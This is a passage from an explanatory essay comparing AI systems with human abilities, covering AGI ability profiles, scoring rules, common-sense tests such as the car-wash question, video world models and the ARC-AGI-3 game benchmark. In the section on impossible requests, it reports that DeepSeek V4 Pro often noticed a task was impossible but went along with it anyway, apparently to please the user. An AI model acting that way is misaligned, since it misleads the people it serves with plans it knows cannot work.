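| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The tests of long-term storage include recalling an address from earlier in the day and applying a formatting rule from a discussion earlier in the week. Both models scored zero. GPT-5 could use information in its context, the text it is currently processing, but would not keep it for a later conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long contexts as an inefficient way to hide this weakness, and doubt they would work for tasks that take weeks. They take a similar view of models that search the internet to avoid inventing facts.

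This profile is much more useful than the total. GPT-5 gained 6 points in mathematics and 7 in reasoning but none in long-term storage, so progress on one ability did not guarantee progress on another. This supports the composition claim for machines, but only in the sense that a system can have some of these abilities without the rest.

The exact numbers need more caution. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks and let anyone grade the answers, so another grader might reach a different total. They also give GPT-5 no points for adaptation, which they illustrate with a card-sorting test where the player must work out a hidden rule that changes without warning. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models a version of the same test, and the models did better on it than on the other two tests in the study. These models had a record of earlier turns and a set amount of reasoning per turn, whereas Hendrycks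 and colleagues used GPT-5's automatic mode. Such differences can determine whether a model seems to have a capacity.

The website of Hendrycks and colleagues lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% is the score of GPT-5, which was released in August 2025, so it is weak evidence of how the leading models of 2026 would score.

### How the scoring rule changes the total

An ordinary average allows a strength in one ability to make up for a weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that this is the wrong way to measure general intelligence, because abilities depend on one another and the weakest part can limit the whole system. Fourati replaces the ordinary average with a generalised mean:

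((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the n scores, and p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary, or arithmetic, mean. As p falls, low scores matter more. At p = 0 the geometric mean, which multiplies the n scores and takes the nth root, replaces the formula. At p = −1 the formula gives the harmonic mean. For scores of 90 and 10, the three means are 50, 30 and 18.

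GPT-5's profile shows how much depends on this choice. The table uses the ten scores from *A Definition of AGI*, converted to percentages, and varies only the score for long-term storage:

| Mean | p | Storage at 0% | Storage at 1% | Storage at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1 | 57 | 57 | 60 |
| Intermediate | 0.5 | 49 | 50 | 57 |
| Geometric | 0 | 0 | 39 | 54 |
| Harmonic | −1 | 0 | 9 | 49 |

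Fourati's own figures for GPT-5 are 58 (not 57), 50, 16 and 0. The geometric mean is 16 rather than 0 because Fourati replaces the zero score with a tiny positive number. Fourati then averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

The geometric mean is extremely sensitive to the difference between no ability and almost none. Raising storage from 0% to 1% lifts the mean from 0 to 39, while raising storage from 1% to 30% adds only another 15 points. Hendrycks and colleagues say that GPT-5 lacks "appreciable" long-term storage, which is too imprecise for this calculation. The 24% is therefore less reliable than it looks, although it does show how uneven GPT-5's profile is.

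Henry Molaison's case suggests that both extremes are wrong. In 1953 surgeons removed parts of his brain to treat his epilepsy, and afterwards he could form almost no new lasting memories of facts and events. He still scored 112 on an intelligence test, which is above average. A harmonic mean of his abilities would put his general intelligence close to zero, which is absurd. But he needed other people's care for the rest of his life, which a high average would not reflect.

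The choice of mean also builds in an assumption about whether strengths can make up for missing capacities. A geometric or harmonic mean makes every ability on the list necessary, since a zero on any of them brings the total to zero. A low total calculated this way therefore can't be evidence that the missing ability is necessary. To test that, researchers would have to look at what a system without the ability fails to do.

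### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Researchers at Google DeepMind published a different list in March 2026. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, drew on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science more widely, instead of starting from the CHC theory. They list eight basic faculties:

- perception
- generation, meaning the production of speech, text and actions
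- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, meaning knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting habits

The DeepMind list also includes two faculties that combine the others, problem solving and social cognition. It omits speed because speed depends partly on hardware, though the researchers recommend measuring it. Hendrycks and colleagues treat understanding other people's beliefs as one part of reasoning, whereas the DeepMind list makes social cognition a separate faculty. Both lists happen to have ten items, but this is not evidence that the mind has ten parts.

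Burnell and colleagues propose testing AI systems in three stages. Researchers first give the system a wide range of tasks, each aimed at a particular ability. They should keep the tasks private so that developers can't train on them, and have someone independent check the tasks and results. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Finally, they build a cognitive profile showing the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty.

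Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median on all ten faculties can match at least half of the human sample, but this is true of each faculty separately, not of all ten together. If every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5 and scores followed a normal distribution, a system exactly at the median on each would outscore only about one person in eleven on all ten, and everyone else would beat it on at least one.

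Burnell and colleagues have so far published profiles only of imaginary systems. They found that good tests were lacking for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, so claims that machines match people in these faculties would be the hardest to check.

They also measure only what a system can do, not how it does it. A system could get full marks for memory by changing its network after each conversation or by keeping notes in a file. This suits the question of which capacities machines have, but even a perfect profile could not show whether one mechanism or many produced the results.

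For the same reason, they prefer to test a whole system, including its built-in tools, rather than the model alone. They argue that the parts are increasingly hard to separate and that people will use the whole system anyway. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, treat tools that make up for a missing ability as hiding the weakness. A model with a searchable file of old conversations might therefore be judged to have a good memory under the first approach and a poor one under the second.

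Testing whole systems, including their tools, seems better for predicting what a machine will achieve, since looking up a fact in a reliable file may be as useful as remembering it, but it is worse for finding out why a machine fails. Burnell and colleagues accept that a system that looks up historical events on the internet shows that it can search, not that it remembers. They suggest deciding which tools to allow for each test and giving people the same ones.

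### What a list of abilities can establish

A good list can support the gap claim by showing that a machine lacks something people have. It is less useful for showing that the gap has closed, because any list leaves things out. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, exclude movement and touch, while Burnell and colleagues include the control of a body. Both lists also start from human abilities, which critics such as Goldfeder and colleagues consider too narrow a standard.

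Whether a system counts as AGI can also depend on which list of abilities is used. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used several families of definitions to assess the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance, not under those based on a profile of abilities or on the speed of learning. One person did all the scoring, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so this isn't an independent test of the systems. It does show why people can agree about what a model does and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

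Neither list shows whether superintelligence requires every ability on it. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in any faculty to fail at some tasks that most people can do, but they say researchers still need to test how each faculty affects real-world performance. A system could also fail at some of those tasks and still meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. Both scales also don't go high enough to measure superintelligence. A model that scores 10 out of 10 in mathematics can't score higher, even if it later solves problems that no mathematician has been able to solve.

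Neither list includes consciousness. Burnell and colleagues mention that conscious thought is critical to human problem solving, but they assess only what a system can do. They would give the same scores to two systems that performed equally well, even if only one had subjective experience. Leaving consciousness out therefore doesn't show that intelligence is possible without it. If some task were impossible without consciousness, a machine that lacked it would fail the task and score lower on reasoning or social cognition.

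## Whether machines now have common sense

Intelligence tests reveal little about common sense, because nearly every adult has it. Common sense is everyday knowledge of objects, people and events, and the ability to apply the relevant part unprompted. If a stranger carrying an empty petrol can asks the way to the nearest garage, most people will realise that the stranger's car has run out of fuel, and will say if the garage is closed. Chess programs can't do anything like this, and for decades many researchers expected common sense to be one of the last abilities machines would acquire.

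### Why common sense seemed so hard

John McCarthy made common sense a goal of AI almost from the start. In *Programs with Common Sense* (1959), he proposed a program that would store its knowledge as sentences in a formal language and reason from them by logic. He wrote that it would have common sense if it deduced for itself a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of its knowledge. In his example, a man sitting at his desk at home wants to get to the airport. From facts such as that his car is at home, the program should conclude that he must walk to the car and drive. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel objected that the program had no basis for choosing this over calling a taxi.

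Ten years later, McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem. A formal description of an action has to cover both what the action changes and everything it leaves unchanged. To prove that a man could phone someone after looking up the number, their program needed a statement that he would still have a telephone. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, it might need 100,000 such statements. Logicians later found compact ways to express the idea that facts stay the same unless something changes them, which largely dealt with this technical version of the problem.

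The wider version of the problem is how to determine which facts matter without checking them all. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated it in 1984 with a robot whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the same wagon. The robot has that information but hasn't worked out that pulling the wagon will bring the bomb along. Its designers then build a robot that considers every consequence of its actions. It has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls and is working on another irrelevant proof when the bomb goes off. A third robot, designed to ignore irrelevant consequences, runs out of time identifying thousands of them.

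Hubert Dreyfus thought no set of rules could solve this problem. One of his examples in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) was betting on horses. A program could consider each horse's age, jockey and past results, but the race might depend on one horse's allergy to goldenrod, or on a quarrel between a jockey and an owner. Nobody could list every such fact in advance. A rule for when allergies matter would also need another rule for when to apply it, and so on without end. Dreyfus argued that people avoid this regress because they have bodies, needs and long practice dealing with the world, so what matters stands out to them.

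In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by having people enter everyday facts and rules by hand. By 2017 it contained about 24.5 million of them, after well over 1,000 person-years of work. When an early version processed a story about a man called Fred shaving with an electric razor, it generated a question about whether Fred was still a person, because it had a rule that people have no electrical parts and had treated the razor as part of Fred. Cyc had some commercial uses but never produced general common sense. Its history supports Dreyfus's objection to handwritten rules, but has little bearing on whether a machine could learn what matters from examples.

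### How language models passed the Winograd test

In 2012 Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed a written test of common sense, based on an example by the computer scientist Terry Winograd. Each Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by only a word or two:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small.

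The program has to work out what "it" refers to, which is the trophy in one sentence and the suitcase in the other. Grammar doesn't help, because both sentences have the same structure. A program that always picks the first noun will get half the answers right. The designers also tried to avoid problems that a program could solve by associating words. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" would be a poor choice, since people often describe women as pregnant but never describe pills that way.

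At a competition in 2016, the best program got 58% right, not far above guessing and short of the 90% needed to win the $25,000 prize. Two years later, Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le at Google raised the score to about 64% with a simple method that used language models. They replaced "it" with each noun in turn and chose the sentence the model rated as more probable. By 2019, larger models with extra training on tens of thousands of similar problems were scoring over 90%, close to human performance.

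Davis and Morgenstern, with Vid Kocijan and two other colleagues, accepted the result in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022). They concluded that the test was weaker than its designers had believed, and that programs could pass it without general common sense. Yanai Elazar and colleagues had found evidence for this in 2021. Popular language models did no better than chance when the researchers gave credit only for getting both sentences of a pair right and kept the models from training on similar problems.

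Those models are now old, and today's would do much better. But a Winograd schema makes the problem easier by pointing to the pronoun and offering two possible answers. In everyday life, a large part of common sense is noticing that there is a problem to solve.

### The car-wash question

A question that spread on social media in February 2026 tests whether a model notices an unstated requirement. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. This is close to McCarthy's airport problem, except that nobody states where the car is or where it needs to be.

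In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to get a car washed, and 42 chose to walk. He then asked each model ten more times. Only five chose to drive every time, and 33 never did. The usual explanation for walking was that the distance is short and walking saves fuel. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that driving might make sense if the car had to go through the wash, but still recommended walking.

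Some of the right answers came from bad reasoning. Perplexity's Sonar models recommended driving because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. One of the five perfect scores came from Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and fairly old model, while the much stronger GPT-5 got seven out of ten. The test has a single question with two possible answers, so a model can score 100% merely because it tends to answer "drive".

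Many people also get the question wrong. Wunderlich's company, Opper, had the data firm Rapidata put it to 10,000 people, and 71.5% correctly chose to drive. This figure probably underestimates what people can do, because Rapidata recruits them through mobile apps, where they can answer questions instead of watching an advertisement and gain nothing by being right. But if everyone who read the question properly chose to drive, 57% of participants must have answered at random, so the short distance probably did mislead some people. Opper sells access to AI models and used the test to promote a product, although it published the results of every run.

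### How distance competes with the need for a car

A more careful study shows what influences the answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, examined seven models that anyone can download, which allowed them to read off the exact probability of each answer. They calculated the log-odds of walking:

ln(probability of "walk" / probability of "drive")

A score of 0 means the two answers are equally likely, a positive score means "walk" is more likely, and a negative score means "drive" is more likely. The question had six wordings, all with the car wash 100 metres away. Six of the seven models rated "walk" as more likely in every wording, with average scores from +2.2 to +13.8, or odds of nine to one up to about a million to one. These six did almost as badly when the driver needed petrol or a new tyre, and got only 9 of 108 questions right across all three errands. The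 seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, got 16 of its 18 right.

The researchers then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they asked the same models about going for coffee, where the sensible answer really does depend on distance. A model that treated the car's presence as a requirement would choose to drive to the car wash at every distance. None of them worked this way. As the distance increased, the score fell in much the same pattern for the car wash as for coffee:

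| Model | Score for car wash at 10 m | Score for coffee at 10 m | Shortest distance at which it drives to the car wash | Shortest distance at which it drives for coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +12.8 | +26.7 | 1 km | 10 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +5.0 | +13.8 | 200 m | 1 km |
| Qwen3-14B | +11.8 | +17.8 | 500 m | 3 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +4.9 | +8.4 | 2 km | 5 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.4 | +6.1 | 1 km | 3 km |
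| GPT-OSS-20B | +2.7 | +4.6 | 3 km | Never |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.1 | +0.9 | 10 m | 500 m |

The car wash scores were lower than the coffee scores by an average of 2.0 to 10.1, depending on the model. The purpose of the trip therefore affected the scores, but only as one factor weighed against the distance, and GPT-OSS-20B's answer would still be to walk two kilometres to have a car washed.

GPT-OSS-120B was right for a poor reason. It favoured walking only weakly, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a small push towards driving was enough to make it answer "drive". In Wunderlich's test, which used slightly different wording, it got one out of ten right.

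Li and colleagues also replaced parts of the question. Changing the distance to 100 kilometres moved every model towards driving. This had between 4 and 38 times as much effect, depending on the model, as changing the goal to buying a coffee, which removes the need for the car. These figures are only a rough guide, because 100 kilometres is an extreme replacement and the ratio ranged from 0.5 to 19 with vaguer wording.

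A bigger limitation is that the researchers measured the answer each model would give before writing out any reasoning. The experiment shows a strong first impulse, but many of the best models now reason at length before they answer.

### When the hidden requirement is removed

The same researchers built a larger test of 142 everyday questions, each with a hidden requirement, and gave it to 14 models that could write full answers. The models averaged 84% overall. Their lowest average, 62%, was on questions where an object had to be present at the destination, as the car must be at the car wash. They averaged between 82% and 93% on the other kinds of requirement, such as a shop having to be open or an object being light enough to carry.

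A model that always picks the more cautious option would get these questions right without noticing the requirement, so the researchers rewrote the questions to remove it. For example, someone going to the car wash to buy a gift card could walk. The average score fell to 74%, and 11 of the 14 models did worse. When a question counted as correct only if all ten attempts were right, 12 did worse.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The rewritten questions often differed in other ways, and only 4 of the 100 pairs the researchers checked counted as minimal changes. The answers were also marked by another language model that had information about the original requirement. In a separate experiment, a marking model with this information rejected 95 of 96 correct answers to questions where the requirement no longer applied.

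They fixed both problems in a new test called CORE-100. It has 100 pairs of questions, most of which differ by only a word or two, such as moving a couch or moving a lamp. Each question offers two options, so nobody has to interpret the answer. These are some of the results from July 2026:

| Model | Correct when the requirement applies | Correct when it does not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 88% | 94% |
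| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 88% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 83% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 69% | 81% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 61% | 71% |
| Human raters | 96% | 90% | 93% |

A model that always chose the cautious option would score 100%, 0% and 50%. All ten models made more mistakes when the requirement was absent than when it applied. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, never missed a requirement, so it would have scored perfectly on an ordinary test, but it acted as if there were one in 18% of the cases where there was none.

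The human scores are somewhat too high, because the researchers kept only questions on which most of the same raters agreed. Unlike Rapidata's participants, these raters were also trained and paid. Even so, their results suggest that attentive people answer nearly all questions of this kind correctly, and that the best models now do almost as well.

Some models still have the weakness that the car-wash question exposed. When an object had to be present, the ten models together got 73% right, compared with at least 92% for every other kind of requirement. GPT-5.4 got only 47%. One question asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, and on average the models correctly chose to drive 46% of the time. However, two of the ten made almost no mistakes when a requirement of any kind applied.

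### Having knowledge and applying it

Models that recommend walking generally have the knowledge they need. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question 20 times, and the model recommended walking every time. When Jo then asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked, the model corrected itself in 95% of cases. It must already have had the information that a car needs to be at the car wash, but it had not used that information.

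Supplying more facts helped only a little. When Jo told the model that the user's Honda Civic was parked in her driveway, it recommended driving in 30% of attempts. When Jo instead had it describe the situation and the task before recommending an action, it recommended driving in 85%. It had described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 successful attempts, and as getting the person there in the three failures.

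Jo tested one model on one question and never asked a version where walking was right, so the instructions may only have pushed the model towards driving. Li and colleagues tried a similar instruction on the CORE-100 pairs, which can distinguish such a push from better reasoning. The instruction produced a reliable improvement in only one of four models, and that improvement was small.

In August 2026, Li, Krishnan and Padman published evidence of the missing knowledge inside two models, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B, in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*. Using the method that had revealed chess concepts in AlphaZero, they predicted from each network's activity whether a question contained a hidden requirement. The predictions were 94.5% accurate for Qwen and 88% for GPT-OSS.

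To test whether this activity affected the answer, they copied some of the model's activity from a version of the question that stated the requirement and inserted it while the model processed the original version. In Qwen, this raised the average odds of the right answer from about 4 to 1 to about 2,400 to 1, but had little effect when the requirement was absent. In GPT-OSS, it had almost no effect in either case. The researchers concluded that both models represent the requirement, but that the information doesn't reliably reach the part of the computation that determines the answer.

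The title of their paper overstates what this shows. They took their questions from the earlier test, in which the two versions often differed greatly in wording, so the predictions may have relied partly on words such as "gift card" rather than on anything amounting to knowledge that the car must be present. Qwen also favoured the right answer on average before they changed anything. The researchers acknowledge that copying activity from a single layer may have been too small a change to affect GPT-OSS. Jo's follow-up question is simpler and more convincing evidence that a model has the knowledge.

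The gap claim is about what machines can do, so having the relevant facts is not enough for common sense. Dennett's first robot had the fact about the bomb, but nobody would say it had common sense. A model that gives the right explanation only after someone points out its mistake also lacks part of the capacity, because it didn't notice the mistake itself.

However, people also sometimes fail to apply what they know. The 28.5% of Rapidata's participants who chose to walk surely knew that a car can't be washed at a distance. An occasional lapse is therefore no evidence of a missing capacity, but repeated failures of one kind can be, particularly when attentive people rarely make the same mistake. By this standard GPT-5.4 had a gap, since it failed more than half the time when an object had to be present. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did about as well as the human raters overall, is much harder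 to describe as lacking common sense.

Dreyfus was right that engineers would not capture relevance in handwritten rules. But language models usually pick out what matters, even though they lack the body, needs and practice in dealing with the physical world that he thought people relied on. The experiment with distances suggests that each part of a question pushes a model's answer one way or the other, with a strength that depends on training. McCarthy's program would instead have listed the facts and checked them one by one. The models' method is fast and usually works, but it can lead them to treat an absolute requirement as just another reason to be weighed.

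### Impossible tasks and newer models

Two broader tests suggest that the problem extends well beyond car washes. In *BrainBench*, Tang (2026) gave eight models 100 questions, in 20 categories, designed to be easy for people. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning, got 80% right. The models averaged 40% on questions like the car-wash one, which were among the hardest, and 95% on questions about exponential growth. Extended reasoning raised overall scores by only about three points and lowered them in some categories. Tang assumed that people would find the questions easy but didn't test any people, and each category has only five questions.

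In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 1,145 requests for help with something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Each request included numbers that suggested a calculation. A model passed if it pointed out the problem and didn't produce a plan. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 54.8%, and eight of the 12 models scored below 30%. More numbers in a request led to more failures.

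The researchers selected requests that had already fooled a strong model, so these rates don't show how often such failures happen in everyday use. The test also seems to measure something different from CORE-100. Four models took both, and they came out in almost the opposite order:

| Model | CORE-100 average | Impossible requests handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 14% |
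| DeepSeek R1 | 92% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81% | 41% |

One likely reason is that CORE-100 offers two sensible options, whereas the other test requires a model to tell the user that the request makes no sense. In 33% of cases, DeepSeek V4 Pro noticed the problem but went along with the request anyway, which may reflect a tendency to please the user more than a lack of common sense. Every request in the test was also impossible, so a model that objected to everything would get full marks. Wu and colleagues found that telling models to check whether a task was feasible greatly improved their scores, but the test would need to include some feasible tasks to show that the models' judgement had improved.

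They also argue that the models already had the relevant knowledge, because four of the models answered correctly more than 90% of the time when asked directly about the same facts. But they asked only about cases in which the model had already noticed the problem and gone along with it. They left out the cases in which a model never mentioned a problem, which made up between 29% and 60% of all responses.

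Newer models from the same company have often done better. GPT-4o got 40% on BrainBench and GPT-5.4 got 71%. On the impossible requests, Claude Opus rose from 44.5% to 54.8% between versions 4.6 and 4.7, and GPT rose from 41.2% to 45.5% between 5.4 and 5.5. But DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than the older R1. These studies don't include GPT-6 Astra or the other leading models released since the summer of 2026, so we can't tell from them whether the gap still exists. Newer models may also have trained on the car-wash question itself, which became famous in February. A fair test would need new pairs of questions, one with the hidden requirement and one without.

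### Physical common sense from video

These tests are all in words, but much of common sense concerns what objects do, and infants learn a good deal of it before they can speak. In 2025 Quentin Garrido, Yann LeCun and colleagues at Meta studied how much a network could learn about objects by watching. Their model, V-JEPA, trained on ordinary videos with parts hidden. It learned to predict a summary of the hidden parts instead of every pixel, so it could ignore details such as the exact movement of leaves.

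Researchers tested V-JEPA much as psychologists test infants, who look longer at events that surprise them. They showed the model pairs of videos, one of a possible event and one of an impossible event, such as a ball rolling behind a screen and being gone when the screen drops. The model passed if its prediction error was larger for the impossible video. On one standard set of computer-generated videos, it was right 98% of the time. Models that predicted pixels, and language models that could take video as input, were close to chance. Nobody had built any knowledge of objects into V-JEPA, so the result counts against the idea that engineers must supply intuitive physics by hand. It is also a step towards the evidence that Rothschild said would change his mind about the need for language, though recognising an impossible event is much simpler than general reasoning.

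V-JEPA scored much lower on two other sets of videos, at 66% and 62%. In June 2025 Meta published IntPhys 2, a harder test with more complex and realistic scenes. People scored nearly perfectly, but most of the models did little better than guessing. Video models have advanced since then, so current ones would probably score higher.

A robot also has to use its knowledge of objects to act. V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in the same month, trained on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. It could then plan how to pick up and move unfamiliar objects in laboratories it had never seen, and it succeeded in 65% to 80% of attempts. This is impressive for so little practice with a robot, but a person would fail far less often.

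## Whether machines can reason and learn in unfamiliar situations

V-JEPA 2's robot arms dealt with unfamiliar objects, but their task was always the same. People also cope with situations where they don't know the rules or even the goal. A chess program never has to do this, because its programmers supply both.

### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

François Chollet based his definition of intelligence on situations like these. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he distinguished skill, which is how well a system does a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it acquires new skills. Designers can produce skill by building in knowledge of the task or by giving the system an enormous amount of practice, so Chollet's measure divides by both. Leaving out many details, it is the average, over a wide range of tasks, of

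skill × difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

where difficulty means how far the task goes beyond what the system has already met.

A champion chess program does badly on this measure. The formula divides its great skill by the prior knowledge and practice behind it, a very large total that was mostly prior knowledge for Deep Blue and mostly practice for AlphaZero. The measure also averages over many tasks, and a finished chess program can't learn any task besides chess. On this account, much of the intelligence behind Deep Blue belonged to its engineers, who worked out how to turn knowledge of chess into a program.

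Nobody can calculate the measure exactly for a person, because that would require adding up everything an adult has learned or inherited. Chollet instead designed tests that require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the expectation that objects persist. In his first test, ARC-AGI-1, the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. Language models did poorly on these puzzles until late 2024, when companies began to release models that reason at length before answering. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on its harder successor.

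Some of this progress may come from practice on similar puzzles. While solving one, Google's Gemini 3 correctly treated the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although its instructions didn't explain the code. The model had evidently trained on puzzles of this type, so they were less unfamiliar than Chollet intended. This doesn't mean it had seen the answers, which the organisers keep private.

### Games without instructions

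In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released a test made of 135 short video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square (*ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). Nobody explains how the game works or what counts as winning. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help.

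The player has to try things out, infer the rules, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. An easy first level introduces the controls, and later levels combine skills learned in earlier ones. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The designers banned letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things and conventions such as green for "go", so that knowledge of human culture would help little. They also used random play to find levels that a program could win by luck.

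The score depends on how many moves the player needs. If a typical person who finished a level took h moves and the machine took a, the machine scores roughly (h/a)² for that level. A machine that takes twice as many moves as the person earns 25%. The Foundation stops a machine once it has taken five times as many, because it could then earn only 4%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, a machine that matched people on the first three and failed the other two would score (1 + 2 + 3) / (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5), or 40%.

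The Foundation states that humans can solve 100% of the games, which is true in a fairly weak sense. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, at least two people beat each game, usually out of about ten. In 342 attempts at the 25 public games, people completed every level 145 times, or 42% of the time. Only two of 14 people finished one of the games. (Each person had a single attempt, with a limit of 30 minutes.)

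A forum commenter, momom2, called the comparison between humans and machines "basically p-hacking", meaning that the Foundation had adjusted its method until it got the result it wanted. This is too harsh, because the Foundation was open about how it selected the games, and a test of what people can do but machines can't has to start with things people can do. But momom2 is right that successful players set the standard, so an average person would score well below 100%.

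### The scores in 2026

The best model at the March release scored only 0.50%. That figure includes a correction from April, when the Foundation replaced its original standard, the second-best human player on each level, with the median player. Scores then rose very quickly on the 55 games that the Foundation keeps private for testing commercial models:

| Model | Scored by | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
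| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | Standard | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Standard | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

Claude Opus 5 might have scored higher with more time, since the Foundation tested it at only one reasoning setting. GPT-6 Astra's scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The two scores differ so much because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the game.

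A language model doesn't remember earlier moves by itself, so at every turn the harness must send it the current picture and whatever record of the game the model is allowed to use. The standard harness passes on the model's written replies, which can include notes. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features the model's maker designed for it.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves but not its reasons for them. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once the total passed 175,000 characters. Each picture has 4,096 squares, so at one character per square the record could hold at most about 42 pictures.

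OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the private reasoning and using compaction, which replaces a long record with a summary instead of deleting part of it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI used the Foundation's records to estimate that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. The private games are harder, so Astra probably outperformed the average person even with the standard harness.

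### Where the ability lies

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even when its reasoning was set to "none". This was 34 points higher than its best score with the standard harness, which it achieved at the maximum reasoning setting. Memory therefore mattered much more than the amount of reasoning at each turn.

But TNW's title overstates the harness's role. Neither retained reasoning nor compaction gives a model any information about the games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with both features, while Astra scored 99.9% with both on harder games, so most of that difference must come from the model. Astra also did far better than Sol when both models used the standard harness.

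Other harnesses do contribute some of the intelligence. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying a few of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but still scored 0% on another. This suggests that people had supplied strategies that suited only some games. Astra's nearly perfect score across 55 private games is hard to explain this way.

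The Foundation argues that a future AGI should be able to manage with the standard harness by deciding for itself what to write down. The standard harness is useful for comparing models from different companies, but it is less fair for comparing them with people, who kept their memories between moves. A person who had to rely on notes after every move would be rather like Henry Molaison, and we wouldn't judge their reasoning by the result. The standard harness also tests how well Astra makes notes, so the Provider Adapter is the better guide to how well it reasons about new games.

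### How efficiently Astra learns

With the Provider Adapter, Astra took fewer moves than the human standard on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The Foundation had expected that even a machine that solved the games would need much more exploration than people.

Astra's notes partly show how it did this. It invented a shorthand to record where objects were, what the controls did and which moves to make next. In one game it planned, in a single line of symbols, to lengthen one coloured part, retract another and then shorten the first. In a separate test, where it could also write and run programs, it wrote one to find routes through the maze game, added rules for combat, modelled the patrols and checked its predictions against what happened. In 2016 Lake and colleagues listed causal models among the things that neural networks mostly lacked, and Astra's program looks very much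 like one.

Counting moves leaves out both the cost of a run and the model's earlier training. The best run cost $18,817, or about $342 a game, whereas human testers received about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved. A full calculation of Chollet's measure would also count Astra's training as experience. The games were meant to make that training less relevant by using core knowledge, but a model could have practised on thousands of similar games. The Foundation suspects this happened with its earlier puzzles, and outsiders can't easily check whether it happened again.

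The games are also much simpler than most unfamiliar situations. Like chess, they have fixed rules, definite endings and no chance events, although the player has to discover the rules. For these reasons ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. Even so, machines can now work out the rules and goals of some new games for themselves.

### Popular games and missing capacities

Commercial games test a wider mix of abilities. In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose judging a machine's general intelligence by how well it learns all the games that people might invent and enjoy. They argue that people design games partly as practice for life, so games together exercise nearly every human skill.

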